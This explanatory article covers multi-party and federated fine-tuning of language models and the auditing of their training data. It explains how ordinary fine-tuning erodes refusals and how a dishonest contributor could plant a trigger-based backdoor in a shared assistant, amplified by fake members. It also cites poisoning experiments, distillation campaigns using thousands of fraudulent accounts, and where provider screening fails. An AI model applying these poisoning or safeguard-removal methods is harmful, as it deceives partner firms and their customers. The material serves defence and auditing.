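# Federated and multi-party fine-tuning: distributed misuse and the auditing of training data from many contributors

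## What is multi-party fine-tuning, and who sees the training data?

Multi-party fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model with data, computing power or trained parts that come from several parties. The parties may be customers of one company, hospitals or banks that work together, or strangers who lend their computers. Some hand their data to whoever runs the training, while others keep the data and send only changes to the model, an approach that researchers at Google named federated learning in 2016. Either way, everyone who takes part influences the finished model, so several contributors together, or one person posing as several, might produce a harmful model. This is known as distributed misuse. The organisation that runs the training might also be unable to find out what the data contained.

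Suppose ten firms that sell household appliances want to train one shared support assistant. Each firm has 500 examples from its help desk, each pairing a customer's question with a good reply, and the assistant would be trained on all 5,000. Whether anyone could vouch for the assistant depends on how the firms organise the training.

### What fine-tuning changes

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by pre-training. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragment more probable. Pre-training takes enormous amounts of text and computing. *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a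 65-billion-weight model that needed about 1.4 trillion fragments and 21 days on 2,048 specialised processors.

Fine-tuning takes such a trained model (the base model) and continues training it on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task. In an early case that OpenAI describes, the job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its recommendations to job seekers. Indeed could then cut the text it sent with each request by 80%, and its monthly messages grew from under a million to roughly 20 million.

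Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and sending every weight across a network is worse. Most multi-party schemes therefore train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the base model as it is. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Large Language Models*, set out as follows. Let W be one of the tables of weights (matrices) in the base model, and x the numbers that enter it. The base model computes Wx. With LoRA it computes

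h = Wx + BAx

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. Training adjusts only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, they hold 262,144 between them, under 2% as many, and yet their product BA has the same shape as W and can alter its output for any input.

The base model for a support assistant would normally have gone through safety training as well. Pre-training on very large collections of text gives a model knowledge that could help someone do damage. In safety training, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and often also trains it to prefer acceptable answers over unacceptable ones. The model learns to decline certain requests, but most of the harmful knowledge remains.

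Later fine-tuning can undo this, even when the new examples are harmless. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how often a model gives unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests, as judged by a second model. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, did so 6.2% of the time. After they trained all its weights on 100 ordinary examples from a general instruction data set, none of them harmful and none containing refusals, the rate rose to 75.4%. With LoRA, the rate was 2.4% after training on the same 100 examples and 44.8% after training on 5,000.

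Together, the ten firms have 5,000 examples. Pooling alone could move their assistant from the safe end of that range towards the unsafe end. But Guo and colleagues trained in one place on one general data set, so their figures may not apply to help-desk replies or federated training. The choice of base model also matters. Qwen 2.5 7B, a Chinese model of similar size, rose only from 7.3% to 9.1% with LoRA on 5,000 examples.

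Researchers still disagree about why safety training is so fragile. One explanation is that a few unusual examples happen to push the weights against the safety training. If that were the only cause, choosing examples carefully would prevent the damage. Guo and colleagues tested this by picking the 100 examples that pushed least in that direction, but this only reduced the unsafe rate to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100.

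The researchers' explanation is that the model still recognises a harmful request after fine-tuning, but this recognition no longer leads to a refusal. They measured how strongly small changes in the weights affect the probability of a refusal. In one component of the model's last layer, this sensitivity rose about elevenfold after training on the 100 harmless examples, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. They also copied the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held over compliant ones. This test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last layer's state almost entirely determines the next word, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the damage was. The ease of restoring refusals is better evidence. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusals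 were enough to bring the unsafe rate to zero. In a version of the model with extra safety training, starting each reply with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%.

The effect of the apology fits the view, which *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes as prominent in the field, that safety training mainly shapes the first few words of an answer. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that the first steps of fine-tuning may miss the weights on which safety depends, but that the curvature of the training objective bends later steps towards them. Under the paper's conditions, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the loss by sixteen. In all of these accounts, fine-tuning can weaken safety even if no contributor is malicious.

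### Why firms pool data they will not show

Each of the ten firms could fine-tune a model alone, but 500 examples cover a limited number of faults and complaints. Wu and colleagues cite a comparison in which models trained on one party's data scored up to 7% worse on a broad knowledge test than models trained jointly.

The firms have reasons to avoid the obvious remedy of putting all their examples in one place. Support conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes payment details, and privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict the pooling of personal data. A competitor could also learn from the conversations which products break and what the firm pays to settle a complaint. One of the ten firms may work in a country that forbids certain customer records from leaving its territory.

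Apheris coordinates joint training for nine pharmaceutical firms, and its page *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* gives intellectual property, confidentiality and regulation as the reasons their data stay apart. Five of the firms still fine-tuned OpenFold3 together, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the drug molecules attached to them. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that training on 20,167 private structures, none of which left its owner, raised the share of high-quality predictions on held-out structures from 35.6% to 52.1%. Apheris also reports that the joint model beat every model trained on a single partner's data. These are a vendor's figures, since Apheris sells the technology, but they show why the firms would train together.

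### Four ways to divide the work

*A fine-tuning service.* The ten firms upload their examples to a provider, which trains the model on its own machines. Wu and colleagues call this centralised fine-tuning. It is the simplest of the four to run, and the provider holds every example in readable form. Such services usually take one customer's data per job, so the firms would merge their files first or let one firm act for all of them. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and even active customers will be unable to start new jobs there from 6 January 2027, according to the company's *Deprecations* page.

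In *federated fine-tuning*, the examples stay with the firms. Each firm trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a coordinator, which combines the ten updates. The coordinator might be the company that made the base model, a go-between like Apheris, or one of the firms.

In *an open run on volunteers' computers*, people contribute processors and perhaps no data. The organisers may pick a public data set and use software to divide the work, or volunteers may bring their own data. Training methods that need only occasional communication have made this feasible over ordinary internet connections. A run can also work without a coordinator. AEPD and EDPS's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a joint report by the Spanish and EU data protection authorities, describes a variant without a central server, in which each machine exchanges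 its weights directly with others.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) is a language model made of parts that are trained separately and joined afterwards. Each data owner trains its own "expert", a block of weights, on data that nobody else sees. A routing component, added without any joint training, then selects which experts handle a given input. In a test on public data plus seven specialised sets that stood in for private ones, the combined model did 41% better on average than the expert trained on public data alone. The experts remain separate in the finished model, so a user can leave one out later without retraining. One firm's influence can't be removed this easily from a model made by averaging, because every round blends it with the rest.

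### One round of federated averaging

The standard way to combine updates comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where the private data are photos and typed messages, but the procedure is the same for ten firms:

1. The coordinator sends the current shared model to the contributors. With phones it picks a random fraction of them each time; ten firms would probably all take part.
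2. Each contributor trains its copy on its own data. A firm that goes through its 500 examples five times in batches of 50 makes 50 small adjustments to the weights.
3. Each contributor sends back its adjusted weights, or the difference from the weights it received, which amounts to the same thing. The examples stay put.
4. The coordinator averages what it has received, and gives more weight to contributors with more data.
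5. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round starts from it. The parties stop after an agreed number of rounds or when the model performs well enough.

The averaging in step 4 follows the formula

w(new) = (n₁/n) · w₁ + (n₂/n) · w₂ + … + (n_K/n) · w_K

where K is the number of contributors in the round, w₁ is the model that contributor 1 sends back, n₁ is the number of its examples, and n is the total for all K. The formula applies to each weight in the model separately.

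Suppose there are three contributors with 100, 300 and 600 examples, and look at a single weight that starts the round at 1.00. After local training it stands at 1.20 for the smallest contributor, 0.90 for the middle one and 1.10 for the largest. The new shared value is

0.1 × 1.20 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 1.10 = 0.12 + 0.27 + 0.66 = 1.05.

The smallest contributor changed the weight the most, but its value counts least in the average. Someone who sees only the 1.05 cannot work out the three values that produced it, because infinitely many other combinations give the same average.

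Each of the ten firms has a share of 500/5,000, or one tenth. If one firm's data raise a weight by 0.5 and the other nine firms' data leave it unchanged, the shared weight rises by 0.05. A coordinator that never sees the data has to trust the number of examples each firm reports. A firm that reported 5,000 examples instead of 500 would get a share of more than half. Firms that do not trust each other's counts can agree on equal shares.

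Averaging the weights of separately trained models can produce a usable model if they all started from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Multi-party fine-tuning meets this condition because everyone starts with the same base model.

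Jiang and colleagues describe the usual practice for adapters, in which contributors send their adapter weights to a coordinator, which combines them and sends the result back for the next round. But the change to the model is the product BA, and an average of products generally differs from a product of averages. Suppose B and A are single numbers, and two equally weighted contributors have 1 and 1, and 3 and 3. Their changes are 1 and 9, which average to 5, but a coordinator that averages the Bs and the As separately gets 2 × 2 = 4. The combined adapter therefore only approximates the average of the contributors' changes.

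In practice, an update is large and reflects a lot of training data. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, each update in the OpenFold3 run was roughly 2 gigabytes. The network between the firms was slow, so the coordinator combined updates only after every ten training steps, and each step used eight batches of data.

### Who sees what

| Arrangement | Raw data | Each party's update | Combined model | Later use |
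|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers upload data to a fine-tuning service | The provider; each customer sees its own | The provider, which does all the training | The provider; customers send it requests | The provider, as long as it hosts the model |
| Contributors keep data and send updates | Each contributor, its own only | The coordinator, unless encryption hides single updates | The coordinator and usually all contributors | Whoever runs a copy |
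| Volunteers supply computers to an open run | Everyone if the data are public; otherwise whoever brought them | The machines that exchange it | Participants, and the public if the organisers release it | No single party |
| Separately trained parts joined into one model | Each owner, its own only | Whoever joins the parts receives each one whole | Whoever joins the parts, and anyone they pass it to | Whoever runs a copy |

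The entry about encryption refers to secure aggregation, which lets the coordinator see only the sum of the updates. Without it, the coordinator can at least compare the ten updates and notice if one looks odd.

The last column matters because a provider that hosts the finished assistant can monitor requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it loses that power once it hands over the weights. According to Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind*, each partner in the drug firms' second joint project gets the model to run and adapt further in its own environment. A partner could then fine-tune it again on data the coordinator doesn't know about.

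### Three questions for an audit

An audit of training data has to establish what data went into training, whether those data are harmful, and who supplied them. A check that establishes one of these often gives no information about the others.

*What data were used?* One of the ten firms could show an inspector a file of 500 polite replies and then train on a different file. To rule this out, someone has to link the inspected file to the update the firm sent. A fine-tuning service can do this with little trouble because it runs the training itself on the file it received, but a federated coordinator needs some other proof.

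Calling training examples harmful can mean that they contain something harmful, such as instructions for a crime, or that training on them makes the model behave harmfully. The 100 examples that raised Llama's unsafe rate to 75.4% would have passed any check of their content. An auditor who reads all 5,000 help-desk replies and finds nothing wrong still doesn't know whether training on them would make the model behave harmfully.

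McMahan and colleagues point out that the coordinator in federated averaging does not need to know where an update came from. To protect phone users, they suggest that contributors could send updates through an anonymising network such as Tor, but an investigator who later found bad behaviour in the model would then have nobody to ask. Even a known sender may not be the original source, since a firm may have bought its examples from someone else. A fine-tuning service knows which account uploaded a file, but it may not know who wrote the file or whether one person controls several accounts.

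When data is held centrally, an auditor can compare the sources with one another. AEPD and EDPS note that this isn't possible in federated training, because nobody can check the data as a whole, and that the credibility of each source may be hard to establish. The drug companies agreed on a common format and quality thresholds, each ran the checks on its own premises, and they settled discrepancies by discussion because, as Apheris puts it, "central inspection wasn't an option". The coordinator knew which five companies took part but relied on their own checks of the data they contributed.

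## How can misuse be spread across many contributors?

If the ten appliance firms' assistant turned out to be harmful, the culprit might be one dishonest firm, a stranger posing as several firms, or all ten together. The harm could also be unintentional. These cases differ in who gets hurt and who could have noticed, so a check that works against one may not work against another.

### Who intends what

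Suppose one of the ten firms is dishonest. It wants the assistant to behave normally until a customer's message contains a certain phrase, and then to send the customer to a fraudulent repair site. Bad behaviour that appears only after a trigger like this is called a backdoor, and adding training data to create it is a form of poisoning. The victims are the other nine firms and their customers. Each of those firms can test the finished assistant, but their tests are unlikely to contain the phrase. A provider that holds the training files could find the poisoned examples by reading them. A federated coordinator has only the updates, and would have to notice that one of the ten updates looks odd.

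The same firm could also sign up under several names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. An update that stands out among ten may look normal once five others resemble it. The victims are the same, but whoever admits the members is now best placed to notice. The five drug companies that fine-tuned OpenFold3 together would almost certainly have noticed a fake sixth member, whereas the organizers of an open training run on volunteers' computers may know very little about the participants. A fine-tuning service normally gives each account its own model, so splitting the harmful examples evenly among ten accounts would produce ten slightly changed models, which the customer can't merge as long as the provider keeps the weights. The provider might also notice that the accounts share a payment card.

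An actor may instead divide the work among several companies, for example by generating training examples with one service and training a model on them with another. Each company sees only its own part of the job, which may look ordinary. The people harmed are outsiders, those the actor uses the finished model against. To detect the misuse, the companies would have to share information, or the one that hosts the finished model would have to test it.

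Contributors can also supply harmful data without knowing it. One of the ten firms may buy 200 extra replies from a contractor and never learn that somebody tampered with them. Harm can also occur without an attacker. Guo and colleagues found that ordinary examples can weaken a model's refusals. Some data sets do harm only in combination. In all these cases the contributor is a victim, along with its partners and their customers. In a federated run, only the contributor can read its data, but it has no particular reason to suspect that data.

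Finally, every member of a group, including the coordinator, may want the harmful model. No member is deceived, so none has reason to complain, and comparing the updates won't reveal the misuse because harmful updates are the norm. The victims are all outside the group, and so are most of those who could notice, such as a company that rents out the computers, a website that hosts the model, or an investigator who finds it in use. A member who has second thoughts might be the best hope of exposing the group.

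### A share of the data or a number of examples?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker like the dishonest firm needs bad examples to make up a certain share of the data, in which case a larger pool would dilute the harm. The experiments were then the largest of their kind. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

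They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens (text fragments) per weight, which is roughly the most efficient amount, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. Some of the smaller models trained on half or double the usual amount for their size, to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

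Success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' writing, meaning how unpredictable the text was. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged writing. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents worked about equally well in a model with 600 million weights, where they made up 0.0035% of the training text, and in the largest model, where they made up only 0.00016%.

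One reason may be that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. Another is probably that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so it gives a model little reason to unlearn the response. A second set of experiments fits this explanation. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor weakened slowly.

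Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, but they did not test this.

The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training, but it is a mild harm that makes a model briefly useless. Their fine-tuning experiments tested a more serious harm and come closer to the ten firms' situation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. When the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar-looking phrase, the model still refused. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5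 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

The largest of these models is small by the standards of 2026, and all the behaviours were simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic safety training. Their main fine-tuning result assumes that the poisoned examples are shuffled among the clean ones. They note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to tamper with public web pages.

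The finding applies most directly to the ten firms if they merge their files and upload them to a service. Adding ninety more honest firms would then do little to protect them from a few hundred poisoned examples.

In federated averaging, the dishonest firm's share matters as well, because the coordinator scales the firm's whole change by it. A simple calculation shows what this does. Suppose the backdoor requires one weight to move from 0 to 1. In every round, the dishonest firm trains its copy until the weight reaches 1, while the honest firms' data leave it where it is. If the dishonest firm's share is s, then after r rounds the shared weight is

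w = 1 − (1 − s)^r

Adding honest firms delays the backdoor but doesn't prevent it. With ten equal firms, s is 0.1, and the weight reaches 0.10 after one round and 0.65 after ten. With a hundred, s is 0.01, and the weight takes about 105 rounds to reach 0.65.

The outcome changes if the honest firms' data work against the backdoor. Say that their training reduces the weight by a fraction h in every round. The weight then settles where the push and the pull balance:

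w = s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − h))

If h is 0.1, the weight settles at 0.53 with ten firms and at 0.09 with a hundred. The dishonest firm's share now limits how strong the backdoor can become, however long the training lasts. Real models have billions of weights that affect one another, so the numbers are only illustrative. The formulas also assume that the dishonest firm reports its number of examples accurately and doesn't exaggerate its update.

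This is why false names help an attacker much more in a federated run than in a pooled file, where one account can add a few hundred bad examples as easily as ten can. In a federated run with equal shares, a firm that invents five additional members raises its share from 10% to 40% (6 out of 15), and in the second calculation the weight would settle at 0.87 instead of 0.53. In laboratory experiments by Ye and colleagues and by the Safe-FedLLM team, malicious contributors made federated language models less safe.

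### Why not use an open-weight model alone?

Someone who wants a harmful model for private use can more simply download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and fine-tune it on their own machines, where no provider or coordinator sees the data. Safety training is a weak obstacle, as Guo and colleagues' results show.

Someone who used an open-weight model instead of a closed one would not give up much capability. For each open-weight model, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka looks up when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a fixed index of benchmarks. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, according to Head Topics' summary of his analysis, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026).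 The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Most of the open-weight models Raschka tracked were two to six months behind closed models when they came out.

Estimates from earlier in 2026 are slightly higher. In September, the non-profit Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

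Open-weight models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which one of them, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. A joint project looks like more trouble than this, because somebody has to coordinate it, every account leaves records, and any accomplice may talk.

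A lone user of an open-weight model still lacks the last three months of progress, which a fine-tuning service for a closed model might offer, although OpenAI is closing its self-serve platform. The user also lacks the hardware for the largest models. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more specialised processors. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. Training normally takes more memory than running a model, so a group that pooled its machines could work with a stronger base model than most individuals could. But one person with enough money could rent the same machines.

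Pooling data is a better reason to work together. The drug companies' joint model improved because each company had protein structures that the others had never seen. People with rare knowledge of, for example, industrial equipment's weaknesses might benefit from pooling it in the same way, and such knowledge is hard to buy. This is conjecture, though, and better prediction of protein shapes is weak evidence of how much such a group would gain.

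All of this concerns people who want a harmful model for themselves. Open-weight models remove much of their motive to conspire with each other or to divide the job among services. A firm that poisons a shared assistant wants nine other firms to put it in front of their customers, which it can't achieve by fine-tuning a model on its own, so open-weight models don't make poisoning a joint run less attractive. Auditing the contributors' data can protect the honest participants and their customers, but it will do much less to keep harmful models from people who want one.

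### Campaigns with thousands of accounts

The best-documented real campaigns of this kind aimed instead to copy closed models through distillation. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described distillation as prompting one AI model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but a competitor who does it to build a rival product breaks the terms of service.

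In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of extracting over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, a harmless request on its own. The campaign became visible only because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in sync.

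The numbers grew during the year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba 151 million exchanges made from more than 3,500 accounts between May and July. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' live conversations to Claude and used its answers as training data. If so, those customers unknowingly contributed to a training set, and some of their messages contained sensitive information.

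OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar attempt in July to extract the reasoning that the company's models normally hide from users. Over two days OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. It then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's weekly measures against such campaigns have affected thousands to tens of thousands of accounts.

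*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, states that Chinese companies also deliberately spread their requests across providers and platforms so that no single one detects the operation. This is the closest real parallel to dividing harmful fine-tuning among services.

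Most of the evidence comes from interested parties. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. OpenAI attributed the core of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. OpenAI was also unsure whether a single actor was behind everything it saw. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation. People also disagree about how scandalous distillation is. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes it as standard in the industry and distilling from closed models as a long-standing grey area. It mentions that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models.

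Unlike harmful fine-tuning, distillation leaves the weights of the provider's model unchanged. The accounts collect the model's answers, and one company later uses them to train another model in its own data centre, usually to build a more capable product. This copy can still be dangerous, because it may acquire the original's skills without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* adds that even harmless answers about defending software might teach the copy skills useful for attacking software.

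Distillation and poisoning also differ in how much data they need. Copying a model took millions of exchanges, and that volume helped expose the campaigns. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. Souly and colleagues used a few hundred examples to train backdoors into their models, so a provider that is good at spotting distillation might still miss a poisoned file.

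It is unclear whether anyone outside research has produced a harmful model by federated fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) sorts eight months of cases into seven areas, none of which is joint fine-tuning. But the report covers only the use of Claude. A group that fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in any provider's records, and a firm that had poisoned a joint model would have good reason to hide it.

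## What do providers check when customers upload their data?

A fine-tuning service gives an auditor the best view of the training data. If the ten appliance firms merge their files and upload all 5,000 examples, the provider can check who the customer is, screen the data before training, test the model before release and monitor it in use.

### A training job on Azure

A customer first opens an account and accepts the provider's terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), for its fine-tuning service Tinker, require accurate account details and forbid customers from hiding their identity. Both these terms and OpenAI's services agreement ban trade in API keys, the passwords that let a program use the service. Someone who plans to misuse a service will probably break these rules. But a breach gives the provider grounds to suspend the account even if it can't show that the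 data are harmful, and the account details may later help it identify linked accounts.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the checks on training data for OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. In November 2025 these checks applied to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Before training, an automated system scans the file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it detects any of these above a severity threshold, which customers can't change, the job fails. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories were detected and asks for corrected data. It doesn't charge for the failed job.

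The severity level matters to the appliance firms because their customers write in about burns and electric shocks, and a check that reacted to every mention of an injury would reject the firms' file. The choice of categories matters even more. The dishonest firm's replies send people to a fraudulent repair site but contain no violence, sex, hate or self-harm, so a check limited to these categories would likely let them through.

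Once the file has passed, the service trains the model on it. A provider could add a few examples of refusals to every training job to repair some of the damage that ordinary data do to a model's refusals. Ten examples were enough in experiments by Guo and colleagues.

Azure then tests the model before the customer can use it. A program simulates a conversation with the model and measures how often the replies contain harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, Azure blocks deployment and again tells the customer only which categories caused the failure. This test can catch problems that no check of the data would reveal, such as the damage that Guo and colleagues found after training on 100 harmless examples. It would probably miss a backdoor, though, since the conversation is unlikely to include the trigger.

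Microsoft runs these evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the customer's Azure service. It doesn't store the training data for the evaluation, and it logs only the verdict on the model, "deployable" or "not deployable". This suits the ten firms, whose files contain customers' names and addresses. But if the assistant misbehaves a year later, the evaluation log won't show which examples came close to the limit or which replies looked worrying. Microsoft also couldn't use the log to find other customers who had uploaded similar data.

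### How other services compare

OpenAI also screens the file before training. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer quotes a rejection notice citing "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The wording suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories in which the company tests the model after training. They cover Azure's four areas and others, such as propaganda, sensitive data and instructions for illicit acts. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many test examples fail. Customers can see which categories failed and add training data to correct them. OpenAI still advises them to run their own tests.

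Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock platform. Automated tests can flag a job because its materials may conflict with Anthropic's terms, according to *Troubleshooting model customization issues*. AWS advises the customer to check the data and contact support if the problem persists. AWS also tests the trained model's responses. Unlike Microsoft, it may charge for a job that fails because of those responses, according to the June 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

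Bedrock's monitoring continues while customers use their models. Classifiers, programs that sort text by type of harm, may also check requests to fine-tuned models and the models' replies. By October, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also set out stricter rules for some models. AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, apart from temporary exemptions for some customers, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS does not list customers' fine-tuned versions among the models these rules cover. Google's cloud service also uses classifiers to look for suspicious activity, and Google may then log a customer's prompts to investigate, according to its *Abuse monitoring*.

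Tinker's terms give Thinking Machines Lab the right "but not the obligation" to review customers' data and their use of the service, by machine or by hand. The terms make customers responsible for their data sets and don't commit the company to screening every file or testing every model. Customers therefore can't assume that anyone has looked at their data just because a training job finished.

Providers have good reason to check at several points. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning against one another, and found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

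### What happens when a detector reads 5,000 examples

None of these companies publishes how often its data screening is wrong, so the following figures are invented. Say that 1% of the ten firms' examples are harmful, which makes 50 harmful and 4,950 harmless. The detector catches 95% of the harmful examples and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then produces

50 × 0.95 = 47.5 correct flags and 4,950 × 0.01 = 49.5 false ones.

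About half of the 97 flags are false, even though the detector is right about 99% of the time, because harmless examples outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. The share of false flags grows as harmful examples become rarer. If only five of the 5,000 examples are harmful, the detector produces about 50 false flags and fewer than five correct ones, so more than 90% of the flags are false.

A person could read 97 flagged examples in an hour or two and remove the harmful ones, but two or three that the detector missed would remain. A service with thousands of jobs a day would need a large staff for this review, and customers with confidential data may not want anyone to read it. Providers therefore have reason to automate the decision.

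The simplest automatic rule is to reject a file if the detector flags anything in it. Let f be the share of harmless examples that it wrongly flags. If its mistakes are independent of one another, a completely clean file of N examples passes with probability

(1 − f)^N

With f at 1%, a clean file of 5,000 examples would almost never pass. At 0.1% it would pass 0.7% of the time, and at 0.01%, 61% of the time. For 95% of clean files this size to pass, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 examples. File size matters as much as accuracy, because with f at 0.1%, a single firm's clean file of 500 would pass 61% of the time, while the ten firms' merged file would pass only 0.7% of the time.

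Providers can avoid this by tolerating some flags, as OpenAI apparently does. With f back at 1%, a clean file of 5,000 examples gets about 50 flags on average and rarely more than 70. If the provider rejects files with more than 70 flags, nearly all clean files pass. A file with 50 harmful examples gets about 97 flags and almost always fails, but a file with ten gets only about 59 and passes more than 90% of the time.

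A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports early tests in which fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards of two models, at a cost of $0.20 on OpenAI's service. OpenAI accepts files with as few as ten examples. A provider can set a much stricter limit on flagged examples for a file that small, since even a detector with a 1% false-flag rate would leave a clean file of ten unflagged 90% of the time. Among thousands of ordinary examples, the same ten are hard to tell from the detector's mistakes, so the provider has to rely on its test of the finished model to catch the damage.

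Some customers complain that providers reject harmless data. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports running a file through OpenAI's moderation model at a very sensitive setting, which flagged nothing. The same file had worked for GPT-3.5 but failed for the newer GPT-4.1 mini. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a data set for planning data analysis had once produced a model that passed OpenAI's safety test, but a new model trained with the same data and settings failed. A reply explains that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests the fault was OpenAI's. These are anecdotes from people with a grievance, and nobody except the customers and OpenAI has seen the files. They are consistent with the arithmetic, but we can't tell from them how common false rejections are.

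### What a random sample can find

An auditor could instead draw some examples at random and read them. If a share p of the data is harmful, a sample of n examples contains at least one harmful example with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

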